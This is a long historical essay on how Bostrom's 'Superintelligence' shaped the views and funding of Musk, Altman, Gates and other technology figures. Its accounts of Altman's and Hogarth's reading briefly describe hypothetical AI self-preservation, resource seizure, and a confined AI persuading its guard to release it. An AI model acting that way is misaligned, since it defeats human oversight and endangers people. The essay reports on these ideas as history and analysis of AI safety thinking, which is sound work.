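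Those present drew up a list of research priorities, and the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). They included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The priorities covered economics, law and computer security as well as the long-term questions, so researchers who thought the intelligence explosion was nonsense could still sign because they wanted software that did what its users intended. The signatures are good evidence that researchers wanted more work on safety, but they only weakly suggest agreement with Bostrom.

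### Where the $10 million went

Musk announced his gift on 15 January. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them, so he was committing the money. The Future of Life Institute gave the same explanation that summer in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, saying that seeing such wide agreement had "moved" him to fund the programme.

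The institute then invited proposals. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 winners. It could spend up to $6 million of Musk's money on this first round, but had to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to spend the full amount if any projects were shorter. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, thought good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. The institute kept the other $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising.

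The institute's figures for the first round do not quite agree. Its annual report gives a total of $7.1 million, but the grants listed in the same report add up to $6.7 million, and a later page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, has $6.5 million. After subtracting Open Philanthropy's share, Musk paid for somewhere between $5.3 million and $6 million of it. The list has 32 research projects costing $4.76 million together, one research centre at $1.5 million, and four conferences and courses at about $450,000. These are the six largest grants and three others that give an idea of the range:

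| Grant holder | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Research centre for AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Getting AI systems to share human values | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Ethical principles in collective decision-making | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when an AI system will fail | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI (equal fifth) | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
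| Stefano Ermon, Stanford (equal fifth) | Reliable reasoning under uncertainty | $250,000 |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | AI threats to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |

By a rough count, only a third of the money went to work mainly about machines that match or surpass people, and Bostrom's grant made up two thirds of that share. Most of the other winners were studying problems that would matter even if superintelligence never came. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that interest in nearer problems "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he saw the use of building ties between the two groups of researchers.

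Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented, even though it was the reason many researchers had begun to take AGI seriously. The small size of the grants may have been one cause. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Google, by comparison, had paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two students.

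The largest grant went to Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended. His institute shared it with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, as the centre mentioned when it welcomed his gift (CSER, 2015). The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the money would make Bostrom's group the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Bostrom said there had been much talk about AI and that Musk "characteristically - decided to actually do something about it". Khatchadourian reported that Bostrom's institute was also helping to evaluate proposals for the programme, which looks awkward. However, Open Philanthropy's staff attended the panel meeting that made the final choices and thought the panel consistently judged proposals on their quality.

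### How far the book explains the gift

Musk almost certainly read *Superintelligence*. He recommended it by name, and within weeks he was explaining its argument in the book's own terms.

It is less clear that reading Bostrom's book changed Musk's beliefs. He already feared AI, and he thought it was near because of DeepMind. His view of what people could do about it changed more visibly. When CNBC asked him about that in June 2014, he had no answer, but seven months later he was paying researchers to work on it. Bostrom had meanwhile written that private individuals could do the most to help. Musk may have taken this idea from the book, but he also knew Tallinn and the Cambridge centre, who believed much the same.

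Musk credited the researchers' letter for his gift and did not mention the book. The letter can't be the whole explanation, because he had been calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons five months before anyone signed it. A donor launching a programme for academics also has good reason to cite leading academics rather than a philosopher whom many of them found implausible. Probably Musk was already worried, and the letter persuaded him that respectable scientists would take the money and do the work.

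Musk would quite possibly have given the $10 million even if Bostrom had never finished the book. Hassabis had alarmed him in 2012, and Tallinn, who had been convinced of the risk since 2009, would still have had the means and the motive to pay for a meeting. The book probably made the gift more likely and helped shape its purpose. Before 2014 Musk had responded to his fear by buying shares in AI companies so that he could watch them. Afterwards he paid for work on making AI safe, as one would expect if he had learned from Bostrom that watching was not enough. The longer tradition behind the book has a stronger claim to credit for the gift, since without Yudkowsky and the people he persuaded there might have been no institute to receive the money.

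### What Musk said at Boao

In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, interviewed Musk and Bill Gates at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of business and political leaders in China. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) includes Musk's answer on the risks of superintelligence. He compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing the energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. He said people should put "vastly more effort into AI safety" than into advancing AI, because the result could be the equivalent of a nuclear meltdown.

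Tallinn made a similar comparison, likening building advanced AI to launching a rocket, in which the first challenge is acceleration and steering matters once the rocket picks up speed. Musk, by contrast, put containment first. By that spring his funding roughly matched that priority, as he had promised twice as much for safety research as he had invested in DeepMind.

Musk's rule was about proportions, though, and did not forbid building AI. Someone who held it could still start a laboratory that spent most of its effort on safety, or one they expected to be much more careful than its rivals. Musk co-founded an AI laboratory in December, nine months after he spoke at Boao.

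## Sam Altman's writing on AI before and after Bostrom's book

Sam Altman wrote about AI in February and March 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* came out. He returned to the subject at length in early 2015, when he recommended the book. No other executive wrote as fully about AI both before and after its publication, so his posts come closest to showing how the book affected a reader's beliefs.

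### The posts of February and March 2014

Altman opened his February post, *AI*, by recalling that a friend had asked him over lunch which technology trend the friend was probably ignoring. Altman said "artificial intelligence" without thinking much, and decided afterwards that he was probably right. He wrote that AI "likely won't work", though he thought the same was true of any new technology. But AGI might work, he added, and if it did, "it will be the biggest development in technology ever".

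Altman was optimistic partly because, he wrote, several private or "recently acquired" companies were making impressive progress towards AGI in secret. Google had announced its purchase of DeepMind only weeks earlier. He also cited Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and believed that all learning comes from a single algorithm. Ng's evidence was that the part of the brain that processes sound can also learn to process sight. If researchers could find that algorithm, programs might learn almost anything. Altman wasn't sure they could, and he quoted Nick Sivo, who compared the task to reverse engineering a modern Intel processor while knowing only how a transistor works.

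Altman was most puzzled by how anyone would make a computer decide on its own to care about driving a car or writing a novel, though he could imagine programs that did specific tasks very well. In the best future he could think of, nobody solved this problem, and computers got very good at doing things while people got very good at thinking. He allowed that people might not want to build conscious machines, but he did not mention that AI could kill anyone.

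In *New RFS*, Altman asked for start-ups working on breakthrough technologies and listed AI as a category. The post was online by 18 March 2014, when apenwarr (2014) linked to it in *I'm feeling unusually optimistic this week*. Altman wrote in *New RFS* that smart people talked about AI with "awe and fear, both for good reasons". He had at least met people who feared AI, but he didn't give the reasons, so the post doesn't show whether he knew the argument about danger. He complained that too few smart people were working on AI, given how much it could matter. He added that Y Combinator was not scared of a company that would need to raise a billion dollars.

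More than three months before Bostrom's book went on sale, Altman thought that AGI could be the most important technology ever and that fear of it was reasonable, and he wanted more people to build it.

### What part 1 takes from Bostrom

In early 2015 Altman published two posts on AI, about a week apart. He had planned to write only about what to do, but after a few people read his drafts he decided he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid, which he did in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superintelligence "superhuman machine intelligence" (SMI) because he thought "artificial" made it sound unreal or not very good.

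Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to appear, but unlikely to kill every human. Bostrom likewise ranks existential risks above disasters that humanity could survive.

Altman then argued that a machine would not need to be evil to kill everyone. More probably, it would pursue some other goal without caring much about people either way, and most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing the bacteria any ill. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence in everyday language, and Altman recommended the book in brackets in the next paragraph, calling it "excellent" and "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

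Altman's treatment of self-preservation follows the same pattern. In February 2014 he could not see how a computer would come to want anything. By 2015 his argument no longer depended on a computer wanting anything in the human sense. Most machine-intelligence programs have what he called a "fitness function", something the program tries to optimize. He thought somebody would probably tell a program to survive and reproduce sooner or later, and that even if nobody did, survival would be a useful subgoal for many other aims. Of all the differences between the two posts, this looks most like the result of reading Bostrom.

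Altman also expected that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical". Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), attributed the fear of such a "hard takeoff" to "Bostrom et al". Altman's mathematics was looser than Bostrom's. He called progress a "double exponential function" because programs and computing power were improving exponentially and self-improving software would improve itself exponentially too. But multiplying two exponentials only gives a faster exponential. If hardware and software each double every two years, their product doubles every year. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, for example because each improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom's worked example has feedback of this kind and is more extreme, reaching infinity after 18 months. Altman seems to have adopted the shape of Bostrom's curve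 without the model behind it. He did keep the uncertainty, adding that the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

None of these ideas was Bostrom's alone. Yudkowsky had published most of them years before, and "the best thing I've seen" implies that Altman had seen other work on the topic. The case that Altman got them from Bostrom rests on his recommendation of the book and where it appears, in the middle of the argument.

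### What part 1 takes from elsewhere

Altman had studied computer science at Stanford and worked in its AI lab (Altman 2014, *New Requests for Startups*, author's note). He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that he had learned there how often programs achieve their fitness function in ways nobody predicted. Bostrom makes the same point with a hypothetical machine that paralyses people's faces into a grin, but Altman had seen small, harmless cases himself. The book may have persuaded him partly because it explained something he already knew.

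In 2015 Altman also returned to the idea of a single algorithm, which he credited to "many respected neocortex researchers" and to his undergraduate adviser, who had become excited about machine intelligence again because brain research suggested there might be only one algorithm to find. He also repeated two points from the February 2014 post: his complaint that people redefine intelligence whenever a program gets good at something, and his guess that creativity might emerge from simpler parts. Much of the second half of part 1, on whether SMI is possible and how soon it might come, expands what he had written a year earlier.

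Altman also mentioned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. One of his four favourite explanations was that biological life always ends up building machines that wipe it out and then, for some reason, make themselves undetectable. This is very weak evidence, since nobody has observed such a machine and he offered the explanation only as a favourite.

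### How near he thought it was

Altman wrote in part 1 that SMI was probably still somewhat far away, but that self-improvement made it hard to have strong opinions on whether it was "ten or one hundred years away". He argued that because people did not understand human intelligence, they could be completely off track or one algorithm short of building it. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that it was "probably still decades away", which is consistent with the median of 2040 in the survey Bostrom printed and much longer than the five to ten years Musk had given a few months earlier. In June 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, which would put its arrival near the short end of his original range of ten to one hundred years.

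In a footnote to part 2, he explained how he would guess a date. He started with about 100 trillion connections in a human brain and an average neuron that fires five times a second, or about 500 trillion signals a second, and suggested working out when a machine could simulate that. For the algorithms, he relied on recent results. Neural networks that captioned complicated photographs had done better than he expected, as had programs like DeepMind's that learned video games from the screen alone. "I am always surprised how unimpressed most people seem," he wrote. He thought unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns without labelled examples, was weaker and probably critical.

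Altman's confidence that AI could be built at all rose between the posts. In February 2014 he wrote that AI "likely won't work"; a year later he found it extremely hard to believe that SMI wasn't very likely at some point. Those statements are not quite opposites, because the later one sets no time limit. But the tone is different, and the footnote, which doesn't mention Bostrom, suggests that experiments were largely responsible for the change.

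Soon after part 2, Altman posted *Technology predictions*, a list of confident predictions that had turned out wrong. It included Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" and ended with the claim, which Altman attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was ridiculous on its face. Just above that claim he listed the people who had been sure in 2013 that bitcoin would soon reach $10,000, so he knew that enthusiasts could be wrong too.

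### The proposal for regulation

Altman had been moving towards regulation for some weeks. *Policy for Growth and Innovation* argued for less regulation in general but "a lot more" of it for AI development. Altman warned in *The Software Revolution*, shortly before part 1, that a few hundred people with laptops in an office building might be able to develop an AI that could end human life. He thought people could not stop technological progress, and proposed "sensible safeguards" and an effort to keep the good side ahead. He suggested that if someone could make a bad AI, perhaps someone else could make a good one to stop it.

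In part 2 Altman called on the US government, and all others, to regulate SMI. He thought a new agency would have to do it, because the government had lost the technology industry's trust. He had five requests:

1. Regulators should look for groups anywhere in the world that were training an SMI or getting help from one, and companies should periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without disclosing how.
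2. Past a certain point, developers should have to take precautions, such as working only on computers cut off from any network, getting human approval for each round of self-improvement, and letting outsiders review parts of the code.
3. The first SMI should have rules built in. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly, and it should detect other SMIs under development but do nothing about them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
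4. Groups that complied should get plenty of research money, especially if they worked on safety.
5. Governments should develop a longer-term plan for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could see was some merging of people and machines.

Altman doubted that the precautions would stop anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link", and he mentioned the thought experiments in which a confined AI persuades its guard to let it out. Nobody knew how to build the rules in his third request. He wanted intensive technical research on both the precautions and the rules to start immediately, and considered it almost entirely separate from the work then under way to make AI more capable.

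Altman's reasoning shows Bostrom's influence. He thought that what happened with the first SMI would be very important, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He also wrote that a good outcome was possible but was not "the default case", and Bostrom had called catastrophe a plausible default. Altman's remedy is less like Bostrom's. Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, while Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which distinguishes between people rather than technologies. A regulator can try to judge whether a technique is dangerous, but almost every founder believes he is one of the good guys. Altman's version therefore leaves room for a well-meaning team to go faster, and his fourth request would even pay it to do so.

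Altman also gave conflicting answers about what a good AI should do about a bad one, and did not discuss the conflict. In *The Software Revolution*, he wrote that the good AI might stop the bad one, but his rules in part 2 allowed it only to watch. The more cautious rule prevents the first SMI from dominating the world but leaves people with no defence if the second one is hostile.

Altman answered the usual objection that regulation would push development abroad by arguing that the head start and talent of American companies were too great for "a little bit of regulation" to overcome. As president of Y Combinator, he was well placed to judge how investors would respond, and he expected rules to work mainly through funding because most venture capital firms and large companies do not want to break major laws.

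Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two posts, especially Dario Amodei. The others were Patrick Collison, Geoff Ralston, Paul Buchheit, Matt Bush, Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky. Muehlhauser was then running MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky had founded GiveWell and was building what became Open Philanthropy, according to *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). So Altman was getting comments from people who worked on the danger, any of whom could have supplied or sharpened an argument that looks like Bostrom's. Amodei later worked at OpenAI, and Hao writes that he and the other founders of Anthropic disagreed fundamentally with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation.

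Altman did not yet run an AI company when he wrote part 2, so he was not asking for rules on his own business. In April 2026 OpenAI published policy proposals that included public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (2026) reports that critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, said the main tension was that OpenAI is one of the least neutral parties to the discussion.

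### What changed and what did not

| Question | February and March 2014 | Early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| How much would it matter? | Biggest development in technology ever | Greatest threat to humanity, though it could also solve many serious problems |
| Will it happen? | Probably not, but most people are too pessimistic | Very likely at some point |
| How soon? | Hard to know how close it is | Hard to know; probably decades |
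| Why fear it? | For "good reasons" that he does not give | Indifferent machines, useful subgoals, sudden acceleration |
| Who should act? | More smart people should work on AI | Governments should regulate it and researchers should start on safety |

Altman already believed AGI was important before Bostrom's book, so the book can't have caused that belief. It also didn't convince him that AGI was imminent. But his discussion of the danger grew from a single word in March 2014 to a full argument a year later, and he became more convinced that somebody had to act before SMI arrived. Much of that argument probably came from Bostrom.

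The comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only one person, and nobody knows when between July 2014 and early 2015 Altman read the book. In the same months, Musk was issuing his warnings and thousands of people were signing the open letter from Puerto Rico, which could also have influenced him. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* presented part 2 as following recent comments by Musk and Bill Gates. Altman's silence about danger in February 2014 may also mean little, since he was expanding on an offhand answer to a friend.

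Altman was also writing for different purposes and audiences, which may explain some of the change in his posts. In March 2014 he wanted founders to apply to Y Combinator, so he had reason to dwell on the opportunity. In 2015 he wanted readers to accept regulation, so he had to frighten them first, and a serious book by an Oxford philosopher was useful support.

Altman was interested in funding AI before Bostrom's book came out. Within months of calling for regulation, he was emailing Musk about starting a laboratory. That plan owes at least as much to his March 2014 request for start-ups as to anything he proposed in "Machine intelligence, part 2".

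## Which other executives were persuaded, and which invested without being persuaded

Bill Gates publicly recommended *Superintelligence* at least three times, in 2015, 2016 and 2023, and he has written that it shaped his thinking. He was far richer than Musk or Altman and knew the software business as well as anyone, yet he never founded an AI laboratory. Larry Page of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook did not share the fear of superintelligence, and their companies were competing to hire the best AI researchers. Any account of how the risk writing affected investment has to explain the choices of these three men as well as those of Musk and Altman.

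### What Gates said, and when

In an open question session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes his reply: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Gates expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. He expected them to be intelligent enough to be a concern "a few decades after that". He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

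That was not yet an endorsement, because Gates named Musk but no book, and the questioner had supplied the vocabulary. Design News (2015) reported his forecast, from the same session, that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and that robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients. He expected superintelligence decades after that, much later than the five to ten years Musk had given two months earlier.

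Gates was not speaking for Microsoft. A few days earlier, Eric Horvitz, a senior member of Microsoft Research, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

On 29 March, Gates shared a breakfast panel at the Boao Forum with Musk and Robin Li of Baidu. He said he took the risk as seriously as Musk did and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book. CSER and Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute, which both had an interest in promoting the book, publicised the remark. China Daily had no such interest, and its report from the same day, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), also describes Gates mentioning the book by name.

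Gates was impatient with people who dismissed the problem. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, quotes him as asking, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Gates also called the Future of Life Institute's new research programme "absolutely fantastic", but he did not fund it. The money came from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

On the same panel, Gates encouraged China to do more research. Li had proposed a state-led project called "China Brain" that month, and wanted the People's Liberation Army to help make the country a world leader in AI. Gates thought it "fantastic that China is stepping up to fund more basic research", according to Wan (2015), in *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes*. But he warned against the approach Japan's government took in 1982, when it launched a grand computing project and tied it to very specific goals and methods. A reader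 who took Bostrom's race model literally would have worried about another national contender backed by an army. Gates seems to have seen no conflict, perhaps because he thought the dangerous stage was so far off.

Gates returned to the subject on Reddit in March 2016, when someone asked whether governments should regulate AI. Hutt, in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, quotes him as saying that this was worth discussing but that he had seen no concrete proposal for how to do it. Altman had published five requests for regulators a year earlier. This time Gates described a danger that came from people. He wrote that "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence", they gain power and eventually control. This is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it leaves out the control problem because it assumes that the machine does what its owners want.

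Gates recommended the book again on 1 June 2016, at a technology conference where he was due to discuss philanthropy. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reports that he paired it with *The Master Algorithm* by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who argues that a single algorithm might derive all knowledge from data, and that inventing it would be one of the greatest advances in the history of science. Gates called AI "the holy grail" and "the big dream" of everyone who had ever worked in computer science. His wife, Melinda, said she could tell what was on his mind from the books in his bag, many of which had been about AI.

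### How the book sits in his later thinking

*The Age of AI has Begun*, which Gates published in March 2023, is the fullest statement of his views. It lists three books that had shaped his thinking about strong AI: *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*. Gates added that he did not agree with everything in them and that the three writers did not agree with one another. Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers who turned to brain research, doubts that intelligent machines would threaten humanity.

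Gates's own argument was about hardware. He wrote that electrical signals in the brain travel at 1/100,000th the speed of those in a silicon chip. Once developers could write a general learning algorithm and run it at a computer's speed, he argued, they would have an AGI that could do everything a brain can, with no practical limit on its memory or speed. Bostrom emphasizes the same advantages. Gates had been thinking along these lines since at least 2015. Liu reports, in what looks like a rough translation, that Gates cited Musk at Boao for the idea of taking a model that evolution produced in people and putting it into silicon.

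Nine years after the book came out, Gates, one of its best-known admirers, accepted that the danger was real, but he thought the algorithm "could be a decade away or a century away", almost exactly the range that Altman had given in 2015. He wrote that a machine could "possibly" decide that people were a threat or stop caring about them, but that the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months before, because the recent breakthroughs had not brought strong AI substantially closer.

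By December 2024, Bill Gates had a new favourite book on AI, *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and was by then running Microsoft's AI division. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'* quotes Gates as saying that he recommended it "more than any other on AI", including to heads of state.

Gates became much more urgent in 2026. In August, his *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) said that people needed a plan to make sure the good outweighed the bad. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported that he was worried about jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that people might struggle to control. In December, his *My open letter to Congress about AI* told American lawmakers that AI would soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks". His timeline had gone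 from "a decade or a century" to "soon" in less than four years. He had known Bostrom's argument throughout, so the change must have come from watching what the systems could do.

### Whether his reading moved any money

Microsoft wanted to hire AI researchers before the superintelligence-risk writing of 2014 and 2015 appeared. Metz and colleagues report that when Geoffrey Hinton and his students auctioned themselves in 2012, Microsoft dropped out as the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and then dropped out again.

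Microsoft's most important AI decision of the following decade was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Gates had recommended *Superintelligence* twice by then, and he still sat on Microsoft's board. But in the account by Metz and colleagues, the deal began when Altman ran into Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at a conference in Sun Valley. Altman suddenly needed money because Musk had left OpenAI. He already knew Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Nadella told Scott to get the deal done. Microsoft wanted a new way to build AI into its cloud computing service. Gates has no part in this account of the deal, though he may have given advice as a director that nobody told the reporters about.

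There is better evidence from after Microsoft had put in another $2 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI executive, went to dinner at Gates's house outside Seattle, where Gates told them he doubted that large language models, the kind of system OpenAI was building, could work. He said he would stay sceptical until one did something that needed critical thinking, such as passing an Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take at the end of high school. On 24 August 2022 (Gates remembers it as September), they came back with GPT-4, which answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Gates had expected the challenge to take them two or three years.

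Microsoft had committed $3 billion to OpenAI while its co-founder Bill Gates, who had read Bostrom, was still doubtful about the technology. He changed his mind after a demonstration in which it took an exam. He compared the demonstration to the first time he saw a graphical user interface, in 1980, which set Microsoft's agenda for fifteen years.

Gates had been meeting OpenAI's staff since 2016, the same year he had a bag full of AI books. His reading may have made him more curious about OpenAI, or his curiosity about OpenAI may just as easily have led him to read. He also regards AI as the great dream of his profession, which would be reason enough to buy the books.

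Gates spent his own money elsewhere because, he said, philanthropy was his full-time job, five million children under five were dying each year, and he wanted AI to reach people whom the market would neglect. He called this "the priority for my own work related to AI". That is a reasonable priority for someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away. Gates read the book, which meets the first condition for influence, and by his own account it shaped what he believed, which meets the second. No investment in AI is known to have followed from it.

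### Other readers, and a founder's notes

Few other founders and investors of the period left any record of having read the risk writing. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe and read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, wrote on Twitter that Bostrom's "new book is excellent". Upcarta, a website that collects recommendations, files the post under *Superintelligence* without a date. Bostrom published another book in 2024, so Collison may have meant that one, but Upcarta lists the post ahead of others from 2022 and appears to list them in order of date. The post is one sentence of praise and doesn't show what he learned from the book.

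Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur who co-founded the concert-listings company Songkick, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and posted his notes for friends. *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* is a rare record of what a founder noticed in the book when he had no policy to promote and no company to recruit for.

Hogarth first wrote down that expert surveys gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and joked that the experts were plausibly at the optimistic end. He did not record that Bostrom himself put more weight on later dates. A busy reader could come away with an earlier date than Bostrom believed in, though Hogarth did not say what he had expected before.

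Hogarth found the intelligence explosion convincing, as well as the idea that one project might then get far ahead of all the others. He connected this with the growing concentration of power he knew from the technology industry. Bostrom had suggested that digital agents could deal with one another more efficiently than people can, so firms or nations of machines might grow far larger than human ones. Hogarth thought this "particularly interesting".

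His favourite example was a machine asked to make exactly 1,000 paperclips. It makes them, but there is always a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it takes over all the resources in the universe to keep checking. Hogarth called this hilarious, but concluded from it that a goal that looks limited can have no limit. He also noted Bostrom's comparison of people with horses. Cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in the United States from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to about 10 million as people grew rich enough to keep horses for pleasure.

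The race to be first alarmed Hogarth. One of Bostrom's unfinished ideas for giving a machine good values is to start with machines already known to be safe and let them build a slightly more intelligent one. Each step must be small enough for the older machines to test the new one's values before the next step is taken. Hogarth saw that this takes time, and that a company or country racing to be first would probably skip it. He called this "terrifying", and observed that Facebook's motto, "move fast and break things", seemed a bad one for something so powerful.

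He ended with two questions about a good outcome. People may still be badly wrong about morality, so Bostrom considers Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should work out what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster. And if superintelligence creates immense wealth, somebody has to make sure everyone benefits.

Hogarth took the book's race model as a warning against haste, as Bostrom meant it, and did not conclude that he or anyone else should build such a machine. Yet he went on to invest in dozens of AI start-ups. In 2023 he became head of the British government's taskforce on advanced AI, so he had both invested in the technology and worked on its dangers, much as Tallinn had. The notes can't show whether the book led him to do either.

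### Investors who named no book

Some of the largest investors believed in superintelligence, but there is no sign that the risk writing persuaded them. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, had spoken publicly for years about his belief in the singularity, the point at which machines become smarter than people. Fortune (2017) reported that he described this belief to entrepreneurs whose companies he wanted to back. By 2024 he was saying that he was put on Earth to create a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human (Daniel, 2024). He expected roughly what Bostrom expected, but the prospect thrilled him. SoftBank later became one of OpenAI's largest investors.

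Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, had worked at PayPal with Thiel and Musk, so he had ample opportunity to hear the argument about AI's dangers. He invested in OpenAI and in Inflection, the company Suleyman founded after leaving DeepMind. Fortune (2025) contrasts him with technologists who worry that AI will destroy humanity, and notes that he co-wrote *Superagency*, a book that makes an optimistic case for AI.

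Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife fund Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he joined the first large investment in Anthropic. His spending shows that he took the danger seriously, but not which texts, if any, persuaded him. Steve Wozniak of Apple said in March 2015 that he shared the fears of Musk and Hawking, but he named no book, so he does not count as an endorser.

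Gates recommended *Superintelligence* to the Chinese executive Robin Li in front of an audience. There is no record that Li read it, and he had proposed China Brain before that conversation.

### Larry Page and the argument with Musk

Page and Musk were friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. According to *THE CONTROL KEY*, Musk brought up the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night conversations after his lunch with Demis Hassabis, and Page was dismissive. So their famous quarrel was one of many conversations they had on the subject.

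Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, give the most detailed account of an argument between Musk and Page at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page described a future in which people merged with intelligent machines and many kinds of minds fought over resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page grew frustrated, insisted that people should pursue this future, and called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms to come. Some of the thirty or so guests had gathered to listen, and most of them took it for another esoteric Silicon Valley party debate.

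Walter Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, also in the Napa Valley. Fox Business took its headline, *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, from Musk's reply in Isaacson's version. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis also dates the argument to 2013, but in the autumn. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk spoke in court in 2026 of a meeting with Page in 2015. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives a third year, 2017, for a conversation recalled in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in which Page made the same case. The book came out in 2017, so Slashdot's date is probably the year of publication rather than the year of the conversation.

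If the quarrel is why Musk helped start OpenAI, a 2015 date fits far better than 2013, because he had dinner with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the July 2015 party.

Page also said at a TED conference in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because going to Mars "to back up humanity" was a worthy goal. That would be an odd thing to say a few months after a quarrel that ended the friendship. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) includes the remark but otherwise follows Isaacson's dates. Most likely the two men had the argument more than once, perhaps at more than one birthday party, and the final break came in 2015.

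Musk has also given more than one reason for his break with Page. He called the insult "the last straw", but he told Isaacson that Page felt betrayed when Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI researchers, for OpenAI, and that Page then refused to see him. He repeated this under oath. If the hiring ended the friendship, OpenAI was both a result of the quarrel and part of its cause.

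### What Musk told the court

On 28 April 2026 Musk testified in Oakland in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk recalled asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replying that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on "an open-source non-profit".

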